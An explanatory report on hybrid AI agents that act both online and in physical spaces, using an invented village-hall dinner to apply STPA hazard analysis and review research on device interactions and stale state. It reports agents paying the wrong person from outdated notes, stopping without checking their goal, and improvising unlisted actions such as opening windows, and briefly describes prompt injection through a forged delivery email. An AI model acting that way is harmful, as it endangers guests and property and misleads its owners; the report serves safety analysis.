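# AI agents that act online and in physical spaces at once: the risks of linking the two, and how to oversee them

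## What these agents are and why linking online and physical action matters

A hybrid agent is an AI system that acts through online services and in a physical place as parts of one task. It might order groceries from a website, switch on the refrigerator that will hold them and unlock the door for the delivery driver. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* that researchers have for decades viewed all AI systems as agents, some of them very simple. In this report, "agent" has a narrower meaning. It is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, with little supervision, and whose steps change something outside the conversation.

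A hybrid agent acts both online and in physical spaces, such as by buying the ingredients for a recipe and preheating the oven, rather than only explaining the recipe as a chatbot might. The nearest term in the literature is "embodied web agent", from *Embodied Web Agents* (Hong, Sun and colleagues, 2025), but a hybrid agent does not need a body of its own. It can act through a connected lock or a caretaker it contacts by phone.

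Software has bought things online for years, and other software has run thermostats for even longer. A hybrid agent acts both online and in physical spaces, and uses information from each to decide what to do in the other. This link can cause failures even when every part works. For example, a grocery order can arrive on time at a home with a working refrigerator, and the food can still spoil because nothing ensured that the refrigerator was cold before the delivery.

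### What is in use in late 2026

Agents that spend their users' money are now a consumer product. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers who pay $20 a month; individual users had previously needed a $100 plan. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they compete with Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, adds that Dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that US subscribers on the $20 plan now get Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests everyday uses that are mostly screen work, such as starting a refund request for a television whose price has since dropped. But one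 of them, rearranging volunteers' shifts at an event, also affects where people will physically be.

Home assistants also combine online and physical action. *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home* (Alexander, 2026) lists spoken commands with which Google's assistant closes a garage door, preheats an oven, starts a robot vacuum cleaner or checks the locks, alongside others that edit a shopping list or move a calendar entry. Amazon's Alexa+ goes further and is the clearest hybrid agent on the market, because it controls home devices and also buys event tickets, books restaurants and arranges services. *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (Amazon, 2026) gives an example that links the two, in which a customer asks about a fault in the washing machine and Alexa suggests finding someone to repair it on Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services. In July 2026 the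 new ways to connect devices and services were still in preview, and Taskrabbit, which sells odd jobs by the hour, did not yet take payments through the assistant but planned to later in the year.

Robots that look things up online exist, but mostly developers have them. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a planning model that watches video, talks to people, and calls Google Search and other tools, while a separate model controls movement (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Any developer can use the planner, but according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, only early-access partners have the models that move the limbs.

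An agent can hire a person when no machine can do a task. On the website RentAHuman, an agent can search profiles by skill, location and price, post a task and pay when the work is done. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports more than 776,000 sign-ups, based on the platform's own figure. Paid work is much scarcer, with a little over 11,000 job ads in February 2026, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*.

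### An invented example: dinner for 40

In an invented case, the hall example, an agent has to prepare a hall for a Saturday evening dinner for 40 people. It has ordered €600 of chilled food, which must go into the hall's cold room on arrival. It controls the door lock, the heating and a cleaning robot, and can contact one caretaker, who is on call but not in the building.

| Time on Saturday | What the agent has to reckon with |
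|---|---|
| Until 09:00 | Cancelling the food is free |
| After 09:00 | Cancelling costs 50%, or €300 |
| 11:00 | Last moment to start the cold room, which needs three hours to reach 5°C, if it is to be ready for the earliest delivery |
| 14:00 to 14:30 | The food arrives |
| 18:00 | Dinner |

The supplier's cancellation deadline and the cold room's three-hour cooling time affect each other only when one plan depends on both. If an agent starts the cooling at 11:00, which is early enough for the food, and finds at 11:30 that the compressor is broken, it has missed free cancellation by two and a half hours. Losing €300 is less serious than forty people eating food that spent the afternoon at 16°C, or an elderly guest tripping over a cleaning robot.

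### Once round the loop

The core of such an agent is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text (and often images) and produces text, including plans and commands. A tool call is model output in a fixed format that other software carries out as an action, such as setting a thermostat to 19°C. A sensor turns something physical, like temperature or the position of a bolt, into a reading the software can use. The software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results to it is called the harness.

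*Words to World* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested current models on 11 families of tasks involving cameras, robot arms, laboratory instruments and household devices, many of them simulated. All the tasks follow the same cycle. The model uses the goal, the latest observations and the history so far to choose what information to fetch or what action to take. The harness executes the call. The model then receives a new observation, a changed state or an error, and chooses again.

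In one turn of this cycle in the hall on Saturday morning, the agent might read the delivery window on the supplier's page, an email from the organiser confirming 40 guests, and a temperature of 16°C on the cold room's thermometer. It works out that the room must be cold by 14:00 and calls the tool that switches the cooling on. The cold room's controller returns "OK".

That "OK" means that the controller accepted the command. The air may still not be getting colder, for example because somebody has left the cold-room door ajar. To check, the agent has to read the thermometer again at a sensible time. Two minutes is too soon to tell whether the command worked, and three hours is too late to help. Dai and colleagues argue more generally that giving a system access to a device does not ensure that it can get informative observations or verify the effect it wanted. They treat timing as a separate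 ability, which includes knowing when to look, how long to wait and when to refresh an earlier observation.

These agents generally did well in a simulated smart home, but their scores varied with the harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.05% in one harness and 92.40% in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 93.61% in the best of four harnesses and 45.08% in the worst. Each combination was tested on only 10 to 30 cases, so differences of a few points mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5's gap of nearly 50 points. Anyone approving a hybrid agent is therefore approving a model, a harness and a set of devices together, and can judge little from the model's name alone.

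### Devices, robots and people

An actuator is whatever carries out the agent's physical decisions. The three kinds are devices, robots and people following instructions, and they differ most in what they can refuse and notice.

A device, such as the lock or the cold room, rejects only the commands that its maker ruled out, and registers only what its sensors measure. The lock may detect a jammed bolt, but it can't detect that the person outside is holding €600 worth of fish. Engineers disagree about where commands should be refused. Much current work leaves the device's own interface as it is and adds checks in the software around the model. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) argues that this overlooks the most natural place, the formal description of which commands the device accepts. *Mimir* (2026), on an irrigation system that runs for long periods, separates the authority to reason from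 the authority to act. The language model proposes actions, but a proposal never directly becomes a command to an actuator. Neither design lets the model make the final decision. For a hall, a practical advantage of a limit inside the device is that it stays in force when the owner switches to a different agent.

Robots can perceive more of the room. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. Parada describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, correctly identifies impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. Judging how much of a job is done is harder. When Google asked the model to place video frames in one of five bands of progress, from barely started to nearly finished, it was right 57.4% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and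 Google says that rival models did worse, but a supervisor should still be wary of a robot's report that the floor is nearly done. The hall's cleaning robot is probably a much simpler machine that stops when it bumps into a chair and can't tell that the tablecloth on the floor is clean.

A person can refuse for any reason and notice almost anything. The hall has no sensor to detect that last week's leftovers are still in the cold room, but the caretaker will smell them. Agents already use people to observe things for them. One of the RentAHuman tasks that JURIST lists is checking whether a shop address exists, which makes the worker a sensor as much as an actuator.

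Human judgement is a weaker safeguard when the person lacks context. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low, a job that requires very little context. But a person told to "put the boxes in the back room" may do so without knowing that the boxes had to stay at 5°C and that the back room is warm. A stranger who is paid on completion also has some reason to finish a job that seems odd instead of questioning it. So the caretaker's judgement protects the dinner only as far as the agent's message explains what the boxes are for.

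### How the two halves differ

An agent can place, change and cancel an order online within a minute, but the cold room takes three hours, and more computing can't shorten that. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, describe another, slower mismatch, in which models, prompts and tool interfaces change within days or weeks while machines stay in service for years or decades. If the hall's owner tested the agent with the door lock in spring, a different model may be controlling the same lock by autumn.

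Actions are usually easier to undo online, where the terms of sale often state the cost of cancelling. Cancelling the food order is free at first and later costs €300. But if food has been warm for four hours, that cannot be undone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, scores physical agents 3 on reversibility and 3 on how widely harm can spread, against an average of 1.92 across all its dimensions. Its examples are autonomous vehicles, surgical robots and factory machinery, so the scores do not apply directly to a village hall. Some physical actions are also easier to undo than some online ones. The heating can be turned down again with only a little gas wasted, but an email telling 40 guests that the dinner is off cannot be unsent, and a second email will not reach everyone in time. Somebody therefore has to judge reversibility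 for each action.

Online and physical actions also differ in the feedback an agent gets. A shop's website normally returns an order number or an error message, and either one is a definite statement about the shop's records. Physical evidence tends to be partial and late, and the agent must infer the rest. For example, a thermometer by the cold-room door measures the temperature only at that spot, and a camera may not show the floor under the tables.

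Online and physical actions also differ in whom they affect. Most online actions in this example affect the account holder and the supplier, who agreed to deal with each other. The physical actions affect anyone who is there, including the driver, the guests and the caretaker's child who came along. These people never accepted any terms of service, and they may not know that an AI system controls the door.

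### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

Coupling is a link through which a state, error or delay in one part of a system changes what another part does. The standard account of why it matters comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who began it in a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) separates two properties that people tend to confuse.

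Interactive complexity is the tendency of a system's parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned, or that nobody can see or understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one route leads to the goal, and spare supplies or substitutes are available only if designers provided them. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, reorder steps and improvise. As Perrow (2012) later put it in *Getting to Catastrophe*, complexity makes separate failures interact, and tight coupling turns the interaction into a cascade.

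His everyday example is someone missing a job interview. A cracked coffee pot makes them rush, and they leave their keys inside the flat. They have lent the spare key to a friend, the neighbour's car has a bad generator, and the buses are not running. Each problem is trivial and has a backup. On an ordinary day, the coffee and the loaned key have no connection.

The link between the cold room and the delivery is tight but not complex, because anyone who sees the timetable can see the problem. In a complex case, the cleaning robot might mop the entrance at 13:30 and the agent might lock the door to keep people off the wet floor. The driver comes at 14:00, finds the door locked, marks the delivery as failed and goes on to the next stop. The agent reads the automatic email from the supplier's system, concludes that there is nothing to keep cold and switches the cold room off to save power. At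 14:25 the driver tries again. The caretaker, who has arrived by then, opens the door, and the boxes go into a room that will get warmer all afternoon. Each step was reasonable given the information available at the time.

A human organiser might well have read that email after lunch, when the food was already inside and the cold room was still running. This kind of delay provides slack, though nobody lists it as a safety measure, and an agent that reacts within seconds removes it. A hybrid agent can therefore tighten the coupling even when none of the equipment has changed.

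How much this should worry a hall's owner depends on whether one accepts Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that some systems with the potential for catastrophe should not exist. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which itself adds complexity, and that designers have better ones. Designers can remove a hazard, separate the parts, or fit an interlock, which blocks one action until some condition holds. Their example of separation is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. In his later essay, Perrow moves closer to their view. He recommends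 modular designs that stop a failure from spreading, and blames Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima more on management failures than on coupling.

For a hall, Dulac and colleagues have the stronger argument, because most of the links are optional. The owner can forbid the agent to lock the door during a delivery window, or to switch off the cooling because of a "delivery failed" email, without affecting the dinner. The caretaker can still drive to a supermarket, which is more slack than a reactor crew has. It is harder to know which links exist. Searching for broken parts will not find them all because, as Dulac and colleagues note, accidents can also come from working components that interact unsafely. In the story of the wet floor, a second thermometer or a spare compressor would not have saved the food, since neither of the originals broke.

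## Finding the hazards before the agent is switched on

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents such as the spoiled food in the wet-floor story before they happen. It was developed by Nancy Leveson, the engineer who, with Dulac and Marais, criticised Perrow's pessimism. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it and treats safety as a matter of control. Somebody or something gives commands, receives information about their effects, and has to keep the whole system within certain limits. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, whether or not a part has failed.

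In one of their examples, a rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device and the state's ferries both worked as their designers intended, but the ferries' movement triggered the device in rental cars parked on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This claim deserves some caution, because they are promoting their own method and support the claim mainly with workshop presentations. But the analysis probably takes an afternoon for one hall and one agent.

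### Losses and hazards

The analysis starts with losses, meaning anything the people concerned would find unacceptable. The organiser and the hall's owner and caretaker might agree on four: somebody is injured or falls ill, money is wasted, somebody steals from the hall or damages it, or the dinner does not take place.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. It should be something the designers can influence. The owner can't choose which guests have weak immune systems but can keep the food cold. Five hazards cover most of what could go wrong on Saturday:

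- **Warm food:** chilled food stands above 5°C.
- **Open hall:** the street door is unlocked and nobody responsible is there.
- **Bad floor:** people walk where the floor is slippery or the robot is in the way.
- **Wasted order:** the organiser owes money for food that the dinner cannot use.
- **Unready hall:** at 18:00 the food or the room is not ready.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", which doesn't specify the condition to prevent. They also warn against naming causes at this stage. "Compressor failure" is one cause of warm food, and an analyst who starts from the compressor may never consider the misleading email.

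Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. For example, chilled food must stay at or below 5°C. A second constraint is that if the food gets warmer than that, somebody must find out and keep it off the tables.

### Who controls what

Next, the analyst records who can command what, and what information comes back. Leveson and Thomas use a diagram with commands going down and feedback going up, but a table is enough for a small hall.

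| Controller | Can command | Gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | The agent | The agent's messages |
| Agent | The supplier's website | Order number, delivery window, emails |
| Agent | The door lock | Position of the bolt |
| Agent | The heating and the cold room | Temperature at one spot in each |
| Agent | The cleaning robot | Progress reports |
| Agent | The caretaker | Replies, when there are any |
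| Supplier's dispatcher | The driver | The driver's status updates |
| Caretaker | Everything in the hall, by hand | Whatever a person there can see and smell |

Some problems are already visible. The agent opens the door for a driver it does not control and cannot see. The caretaker and the agent can both switch off the cold room, and neither automatically learns what the other has done. Leveson and Thomas also stress that control does not imply obedience, so the caretaker's row means only that the agent can ask the caretaker to act.

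### Four ways for a command to go wrong

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. There are four types: the controller fails to give a command the situation requires, gives one the situation makes dangerous, gives a suitable one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops one too soon or continues it too long. Leveson and Thomas call these types "provably complete". For each command in the hall, the analyst tries to find at least one example of each type.

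| Command | Not given | Given in the wrong situation | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place order | No food comes (unready hall) | The first confirmation got lost, the agent orders again and 80 portions arrive (wasted order) | The order becomes binding before anyone has checked that the cold room works (warm food) | Does not apply, since an order has no duration |
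| Unlock door | The driver finds the door locked and leaves (unready hall) | The door opens for a delivery that the supplier has moved to 16:00 (open hall) | The door opens at 14:20, after the driver has left the boxes in the sun (warm food) | The door stays unlocked after the driver has gone (open hall) |
| Cool room | The boxes go into a room at 16°C (warm food) | The agent sets −5°C instead of 5°C and the salads freeze (wasted order) | Cooling starts at 12:30 and the room is ready only at 15:30 (warm food) | Cooling stops after a "delivery failed" email, and the driver then returns (warm food) |
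| Start robot | Last night's spilt drink is still on the floor (bad floor) | The robot mops the entrance while the driver carries boxes through it (bad floor) | Mopping starts at 17:45 and the first guests walk in on a wet floor (bad floor) | The agent stops the robot in a doorway, where a guest trips over it (bad floor) |
| Instruct caretaker | Nobody takes the boxes in (warm food) | The message names the back room, which is warm (warm food) | The message goes out at 14:00 and the caretaker lives 40 minutes away (warm food) | The agent sends the caretaker home before the last boxes are in (warm food) |

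Many of these hazards involve only one half of the system, physical or online. A refrigeration engineer would spot the risk of frozen salads, and a web developer would spot the risk of a double order. But neither would be likely to notice that the door could open for a delivery at the wrong hour, because suppliers often reschedule deliveries and a lock that opens at its set time is working correctly. The hazard exists only because the lock's timetable depends on the supplier's. Similarly, it is only because the two halves are linked that an email can stop the cooling, or that an order can become binding before anyone has tested the cold room.

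Each entry should state the controller, the command, the type of error, the situation and the hazard. For the moved delivery, analysts would write that the agent unlocks the street door at 14:00 while no driver is due and the hall is empty, which leaves the hall open. They should describe the situation as it actually is, because "while the agent wrongly expects a driver" includes one cause of the error, and there may be others.

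The last step is to find those causes. If the supplier changed the delivery time at 11:15, the agent may have read the delivery page at 09:30 and not checked it again, so it was relying on outdated information (a stale state). The supplier may have phoned the organiser, so that no message reached the agent. The agent may have read the new time and corrected the calendar, but not cancelled the timer it had already set on the lock. Or it may have cancelled the timer while the lock was offline, so the lock never received the cancellation. The supplier may also have changed nothing, and a burglar may have sent a forged email about an early delivery. This is one use of prompt injection, in which an AI system treats an outsider's text as an instruction.

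Reading the page again at 13:55 deals with only some of these causes. If the agent instead unlocks the door only when a driver rings the bell and gives the order number, the lock no longer depends on a timetable, which removes most of them. A burglar would also need the order number. The new design needs its own entries in the table, such as a driver who can't find the bell.

Leveson and Thomas want unsafe commands listed even where a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard also fails. An owner who leaves the open door off the list because "the caretaker will be there" overlooks the hazard of an open door when the caretaker is absent.

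### Links that run through the room

Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the control diagram does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how fire spreads. Devices in one room also affect each other through the air, the light and the floor, without exchanging messages.

Smart-home researchers began to map these links systematically around 2018. They studied automation apps, most of which follow a rule like "when this happens, do that". Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, built a tool called IoTMon and ran it on 185 official apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform. The tool extracts each app's triggers and actions, and uses the apps' descriptions to identify seven physical channels: temperature, humidity, light, location, motion, smoke and leaking water. It links two apps when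 one changes something that triggers the other. For example, an app that turns on a heater at a set time can warm a room until another app opens the windows, which helps a burglar. The tool found 162 such hidden chains, of which Ding and Hu rated 37 highly risky.

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) turned 65 apps into models of their possible states and automatically checked them against 35 properties that a home should have. Nine apps violated a property on their own, and combining the apps exposed eleven further violations. In the worst example, a smoke-alarm app opens a water valve to feed the fire sprinklers, then a leak-detector app detects water on the floor and closes the valve.

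A chain of device interactions that looks possible on paper may not occur in a real house. An oven gives off heat, for example, but a thermometer across the kitchen may never register it. In *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly each device affected each sensor in an actual house with 14 actuators, six sensors and 39 apps. They found 16 violations and reproduced all of them with the real devices. In one, a robot vacuum starts when the owner leaves, a motion sensor detects it, and another app unlocks the patio door. Some links need several devices running at once. The air conditioner, washer and dryer together were loud enough to set off apps that react to sound.

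Ozmen and colleagues estimate that IoTMon would have found only two of the 16 violations and raised 18 false alarms. That comparison is a little unfair, because 14 of the violations break rules about what an app's owner intended, which Ozmen and colleagues wrote themselves and the older tools never checked. Their result on moving the furniture is more useful to a hall owner, because it shows that an analysis of a room is valid only for the way the room was arranged at the time. After they moved a television and the light and sound sensors, three of the physical links behind the violations disappeared and two new ones appeared.

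*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) compares ten tools from 2019 to 2025, only four of which model effects on the environment. It then tests whether a language model can spot conflicts among 203 automation rules in 70 simulated apartments, where 88 of the rules conflicted with another. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 46 of the 88 when given only the text of the rules, and 18 when also given a graph of what each device affects. With seven worked examples added, it missed nine and raised no false alarms, though Marghalani and colleagues expect real homes to be harder.

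Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and current models would probably do better from the text alone, for example by guessing that a robot vacuum sets off motion sensors. But one of the conflicts depends on a connection that no model can guess. A rule switches off a smart plug at night to save energy, and a security camera happens to draw its power from that plug. Neither rule mentions this, so somebody has to check where the camera is plugged in.

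In the hall, such a chain can end in a payment. Suppose the agent takes movement at the entrance's motion sensor at 14:05 to mean that the driver has come in, but the sensor has picked up the cleaning robot. The agent confirms receipt on the supplier's website while the food is still on the van. This releases the money and starts the period for reporting missing goods. To find links like this, the owner can use the method of Ozmen and colleagues and run each device alone for half an hour while recording every sensor. The cold room needs longer because it responds slowly. If a sensor reacts to a device it isn't meant to monitor, the owner adds an arrow between the two in the control diagram.

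### Is sound reasoning enough?

Language models are now good at planning a Saturday like this one, so one might expect better reasoning to solve the problem. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that it will not. Their survey covers robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act physically. They attribute many failures to a mismatch between the reasoning and the physical world, which they distinguish both from flaws in the language model and from classic faults in computer-controlled machinery. They make four claims:

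1. **A plan can make sense in words and still be physically dangerous.** Language leaves out force, friction and timing. "Clean the entrance before the driver comes" is a sensible instruction, and it produces a wet floor.
2. **The same action can have very different results in different physical states.** Switching off the cold room saves power when it is empty and ruins €600 of food when it is full. A check made in advance may therefore not hold when the action happens.
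3. **Small errors grow as they pass through perception, decision and action.** The thermometer by the cold-room door shows 5°C while the back shelf is at 9°C. The agent records the room as ready, and the doubt about the back shelf is gone from every later step.
4. **Steps that are safe one by one can be unsafe together.** Locking the door to protect people from a wet floor is safe, and so is not cooling an empty room.

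Ma and colleagues give a short formal account of the fourth claim. A language model picks the goal *g*\* that best fits its instructions. A planner picks the plan *τ*\* that scores best, given *g*\* and an estimate *ŝ* of the state of the world. A controller then picks the signals *u*\* that follow *τ*\* most closely, given *ŝ*. Even if each choice is the best by its own measure, carrying out all three can do harm when the machine acts in the real state *s*. They attribute this to the handovers, where each layer passes on less information than it had. For example, the organiser might tell the agent that many guests are over 80 and the fish must stay cold, but the caretaker reads only the plan, which contains just "boxes inside by 14:30".

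A safety engineer could reply that none of this is new. Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action by the situation in which it occurs, which amounts to the second claim. Two accidents they describe, neither involving a language model, illustrate the third and fourth. The Mars Polar Lander illustrates the third. Its legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The disabled cars on the ferry illustrate the fourth.

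Ma and colleagues also overstate the contrast with software when they write that identical inputs produce identical outputs in digital systems. For example, clicking "cancel order" costs the organiser nothing at 08:59 but €300 at 09:01.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, put the engineers' case in mathematical form. They make the language model a slow supervisor that only adjusts settings, while a fast, proven controller does the moment-to-moment work. Engineers can then treat the model's weaknesses as familiar problems: slow answers are delays, failed calls are lost messages, and wrong answers are disturbances. The model delivers the setting *θ*\* + *δ*, where *θ*\* is the ideal setting and *δ* is the model's error. Suppose the probability of an error larger than *ε* is small and has a known upper limit, and the controller's output changes by at most *L* times the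 error. Then, except in those rare cases, the disturbance is at most *Lε*, and control engineers have long known how to build systems that withstand limited disturbances.

This works well for the cold room. If the room's own controller accepts only targets between 2°C and 5°C, the agent can no longer freeze the salads, however badly it reasons. It works less well for the door, because the agent either opens the hall to the street or does not, and unlocking it at the wrong hour is as serious as unlocking it on the wrong day. No one has a reliable figure for how often an agent will make a large mistake in an unfamiliar situation. Du and Chan acknowledge this, calling their result a design template rather than a theorem and naming the widespread lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

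The engineers are right about the causes. Every failure that Ma and colleagues describe would fit in an STPA table, and a hall owner who fills one in will catch most of them without any new theory. But established methods reveal a fault only if somebody applies them to the right list of commands. This list is hard to write because the system keeps changing its own objectives, priorities and sequences of action, a feature that Ma and colleagues mention in passing under their fourth claim.

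### When the agent makes up its own plan

At 13:00 on Saturday the cold room is stuck at 12°C. An agent with a web browser, a budget and the caretaker's phone number might order ice, ask the restaurant next door for fridge space, hire a stranger on RentAHuman to carry boxes there, or have the caretaker open all the windows to let in the cold January air. Some of these ideas are good, but the table lists none of them, and the open windows would let anybody into the hall.

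The proof that there are only four types of unsafe control action covers the ways in which a given command can go wrong. It does not guarantee that the analyst has listed every command, or thought of every situation in which the agent might give one. The list of commands is short for an agent that controls only a lock and a thermostat, but open-ended for one that can use a browser, send email and hire people.

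Finding causes also gets harder. When a conventional controller gives a bad command, an engineer can look up the rule that produced it. *RL-STPA* (2026), on controllers that learn by trial and error, similarly notes that the method's steps map clearly to engineered components but that analysts have to reinterpret them for trained neural networks. For a language model, the explanation may go no further than "the agent chose badly," which suggests no particular fix.

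One answer is to narrow the agent's job. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose agents are difficult to secure because their scope is too wide for precise safety requirements. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an agent with three tools and one task, resolving calendar conflicts. In their example, the agent moves a meeting to make room for the user's medical appointment and emails colleagues the reason. They derive requirements from what each affected person could lose, then turn these into rules that software outside the agent enforces on every tool call. The rules forbid some sequences of calls, require others, allow harmless ones without asking the user, and leave doubtful ones for the user to decide.

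For the moved delivery, a sequence rule could require that whenever the delivery time changes, the agent's next call resets or cancels the lock's timer. The agent could then plan freely without leaving the old timer in place, provided the change reaches the software. Doshi and colleagues have so far checked their idea only in a formal model, where a program searched all sequences up to a certain length. It quickly found a leak of private data without the rules and found none with them. Such a check covers tool calls and the labels on data, but not physical conditions such as whether the cold-room door is ajar.

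The list of hazards remains more useful than the list of commands when an agent makes its own plans. Chilled food above 5°C is a hazard whether or not the analyst foresaw the plan that let it get warm. A separate thermometer that sends an alarm to the caretaker's phone protects the guests in both cases, without tracking what the agent does. So for an agent that plans freely, the owner should put more of the effort into detecting the five hazards directly, and into deciding for each one what safe state to leave the hall in if the agent has to stop. Detection has limits too. An alarm at 15:00 can prevent spoiled fish from being served, but the owner still has to find another dinner for 40 by 18:00.

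An AI model asked to fill in the table will probably suggest entries that the owner would miss, but using one adds hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds hazards including a model call that nobody logged, instructions that changed between runs, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A simpler problem for a hall owner is that the model works from the description it gets, which may leave out that the camera shares a plug with the lamp or that the back room gets the afternoon sun. The caretaker should therefore check the finished table on site, and again whenever somebody moves a sensor or gives the agent a new tool.

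## Keeping the agent's records true to the room

On the Saturday of the dinner, the agent works from records showing that the delivery is due at 14:00, the cold room is at 4°C and the cupboard holds 48 plates. If one of these records is wrong, even a careful plan can fail. For example, the fish could spoil if the cold room is warmer than recorded.

Records of physical things are often wrong, even where keeping them is somebody's job. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Encino Branch, Encino, CA* (2025) describes a California post office where staff scanned 425 packages as "Delivered" within three months while the packages were still in the building. One morning in August 2025, the auditors looked up the tracking history of all 27 packages waiting at the carriers' desks and found that 19 already had a "Delivered" scan. The auditors chose this branch mainly because customers there asked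 about deliveries more often than elsewhere in the district, so the branch is probably worse than average.

Shops also have trouble keeping their stock records accurate. According to ECR Retail Loss' *Fix Broken Inventory Records to Grow Sales by 11%*, about 65% of stock records were wrong in 11 stores of a large British grocer. Records that were too high were typically off by four units, and those that were too low by three. An earlier report on several retailers, ECR Community's *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing*, put the share of wrong records at about 60%.

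### Unobserved, stale or disputed

Sometimes a record is wrong because nobody ever observed what it describes. A stock system that adds what a shop buys and subtracts what it sells will still list a jar that broke in the storeroom. An agent makes the same mistake if it records 48 plates because somebody ordered 48 last year, or records the food as present because the supplier's page shows "delivered". These errors are hard to spot because the records all come from the same order and so agree with each other. An agent's record of its own actions can also have gaps, as with a café agent that forgot its past orders, or a purchase request that got an unclear reply.

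Other errors come from stale state, which is information that was true when the agent read it but is no longer true when the agent acts on it. For example, the caretaker carries the spare tables down to the cellar at noon, and at 13:00 the agent tells the caterers to fetch them from the stage. A slow sensor has the same effect. If a battery-powered thermometer transmits every 30 minutes, the latest reading can still be 4°C almost half an hour after somebody propped the cold-room door open.

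Two sources can also disagree. For example, the supplier's page shows a delivery at 14:10, but the lock on the street door has not opened since 11:00. This is the easiest fault to catch if the software keeps both records instead of overwriting one with the other.

Each fault needs a different remedy. Rereading the order history won't reveal a broken plate, so somebody has to count the plates. A stale state needs a new reading, and a disagreement needs a rule about which source to believe. Researchers also separate the faults when they test agents. *When Memory Lies* (2026) lets the agent see its whole simulated grid, so that outdated squares can't be confused with undiscovered ones. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) combines hidden state, noisy sensing, changing conditions and drift in the agent's own state, but can adjust them to find which one causes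 a failure.

### When nothing announces the change

A shop's website doesn't send a message when somebody unplugs the cold room. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, measured how agents respond to unannounced changes, using simulated apps such as payments, email and music. The agent did each task six times and could keep notes. After the third time, the experimenters silently changed a record that the answer or action depended on. In one example, the agent has to pay back a friend whose phone number now belongs to somebody else.

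On the 700 main tasks, an agent that reused its notes succeeded 83% of the time when nothing had changed and 18% of the time after a change. An agent with no memory succeeded 69% of the time after a change, so outdated notes were much worse than none. In 849 attempts at tasks that required an action, the agent with notes acted on the wrong target 143 times, for example by paying a stranger. It did so only once when software first checked whether the facts behind a note still held.

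These experiments used a fairly small model, and a stronger one might be more suspicious. But it would have little reason to be, because the note was accurate when the agent wrote it and the new request looked the same as the old one. Dai and colleagues note more generally that language models cannot directly observe changes that have already occurred.

Agents can also miss a change that does leave signs. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 227 simulated tasks in which something changes midway, such as the price of a flight. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35%. Some models kept repeating a plan that no longer worked. Others noticed an error but mistook its cause, such as by treating a new restriction as a typo. Others worked around the problem, then stopped without checking that they had achieved the goal.

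Newer models probably do better, though unevenly. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where some commands stop working, Claude Sonnet 5 issued 2.33 outdated commands per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash issued 0.93. Access to a memory halved Gemini's rate but raised the older Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, so an owner can't assume that adding a memory will make an agent more reliable.

A clock does not solve the problem either. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models' decisions with people's judgements about when an agent should look something up again and when it could rely on an earlier answer. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A general reminder about elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models considerably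 but most others very little. Further training on such decisions helped a lot.

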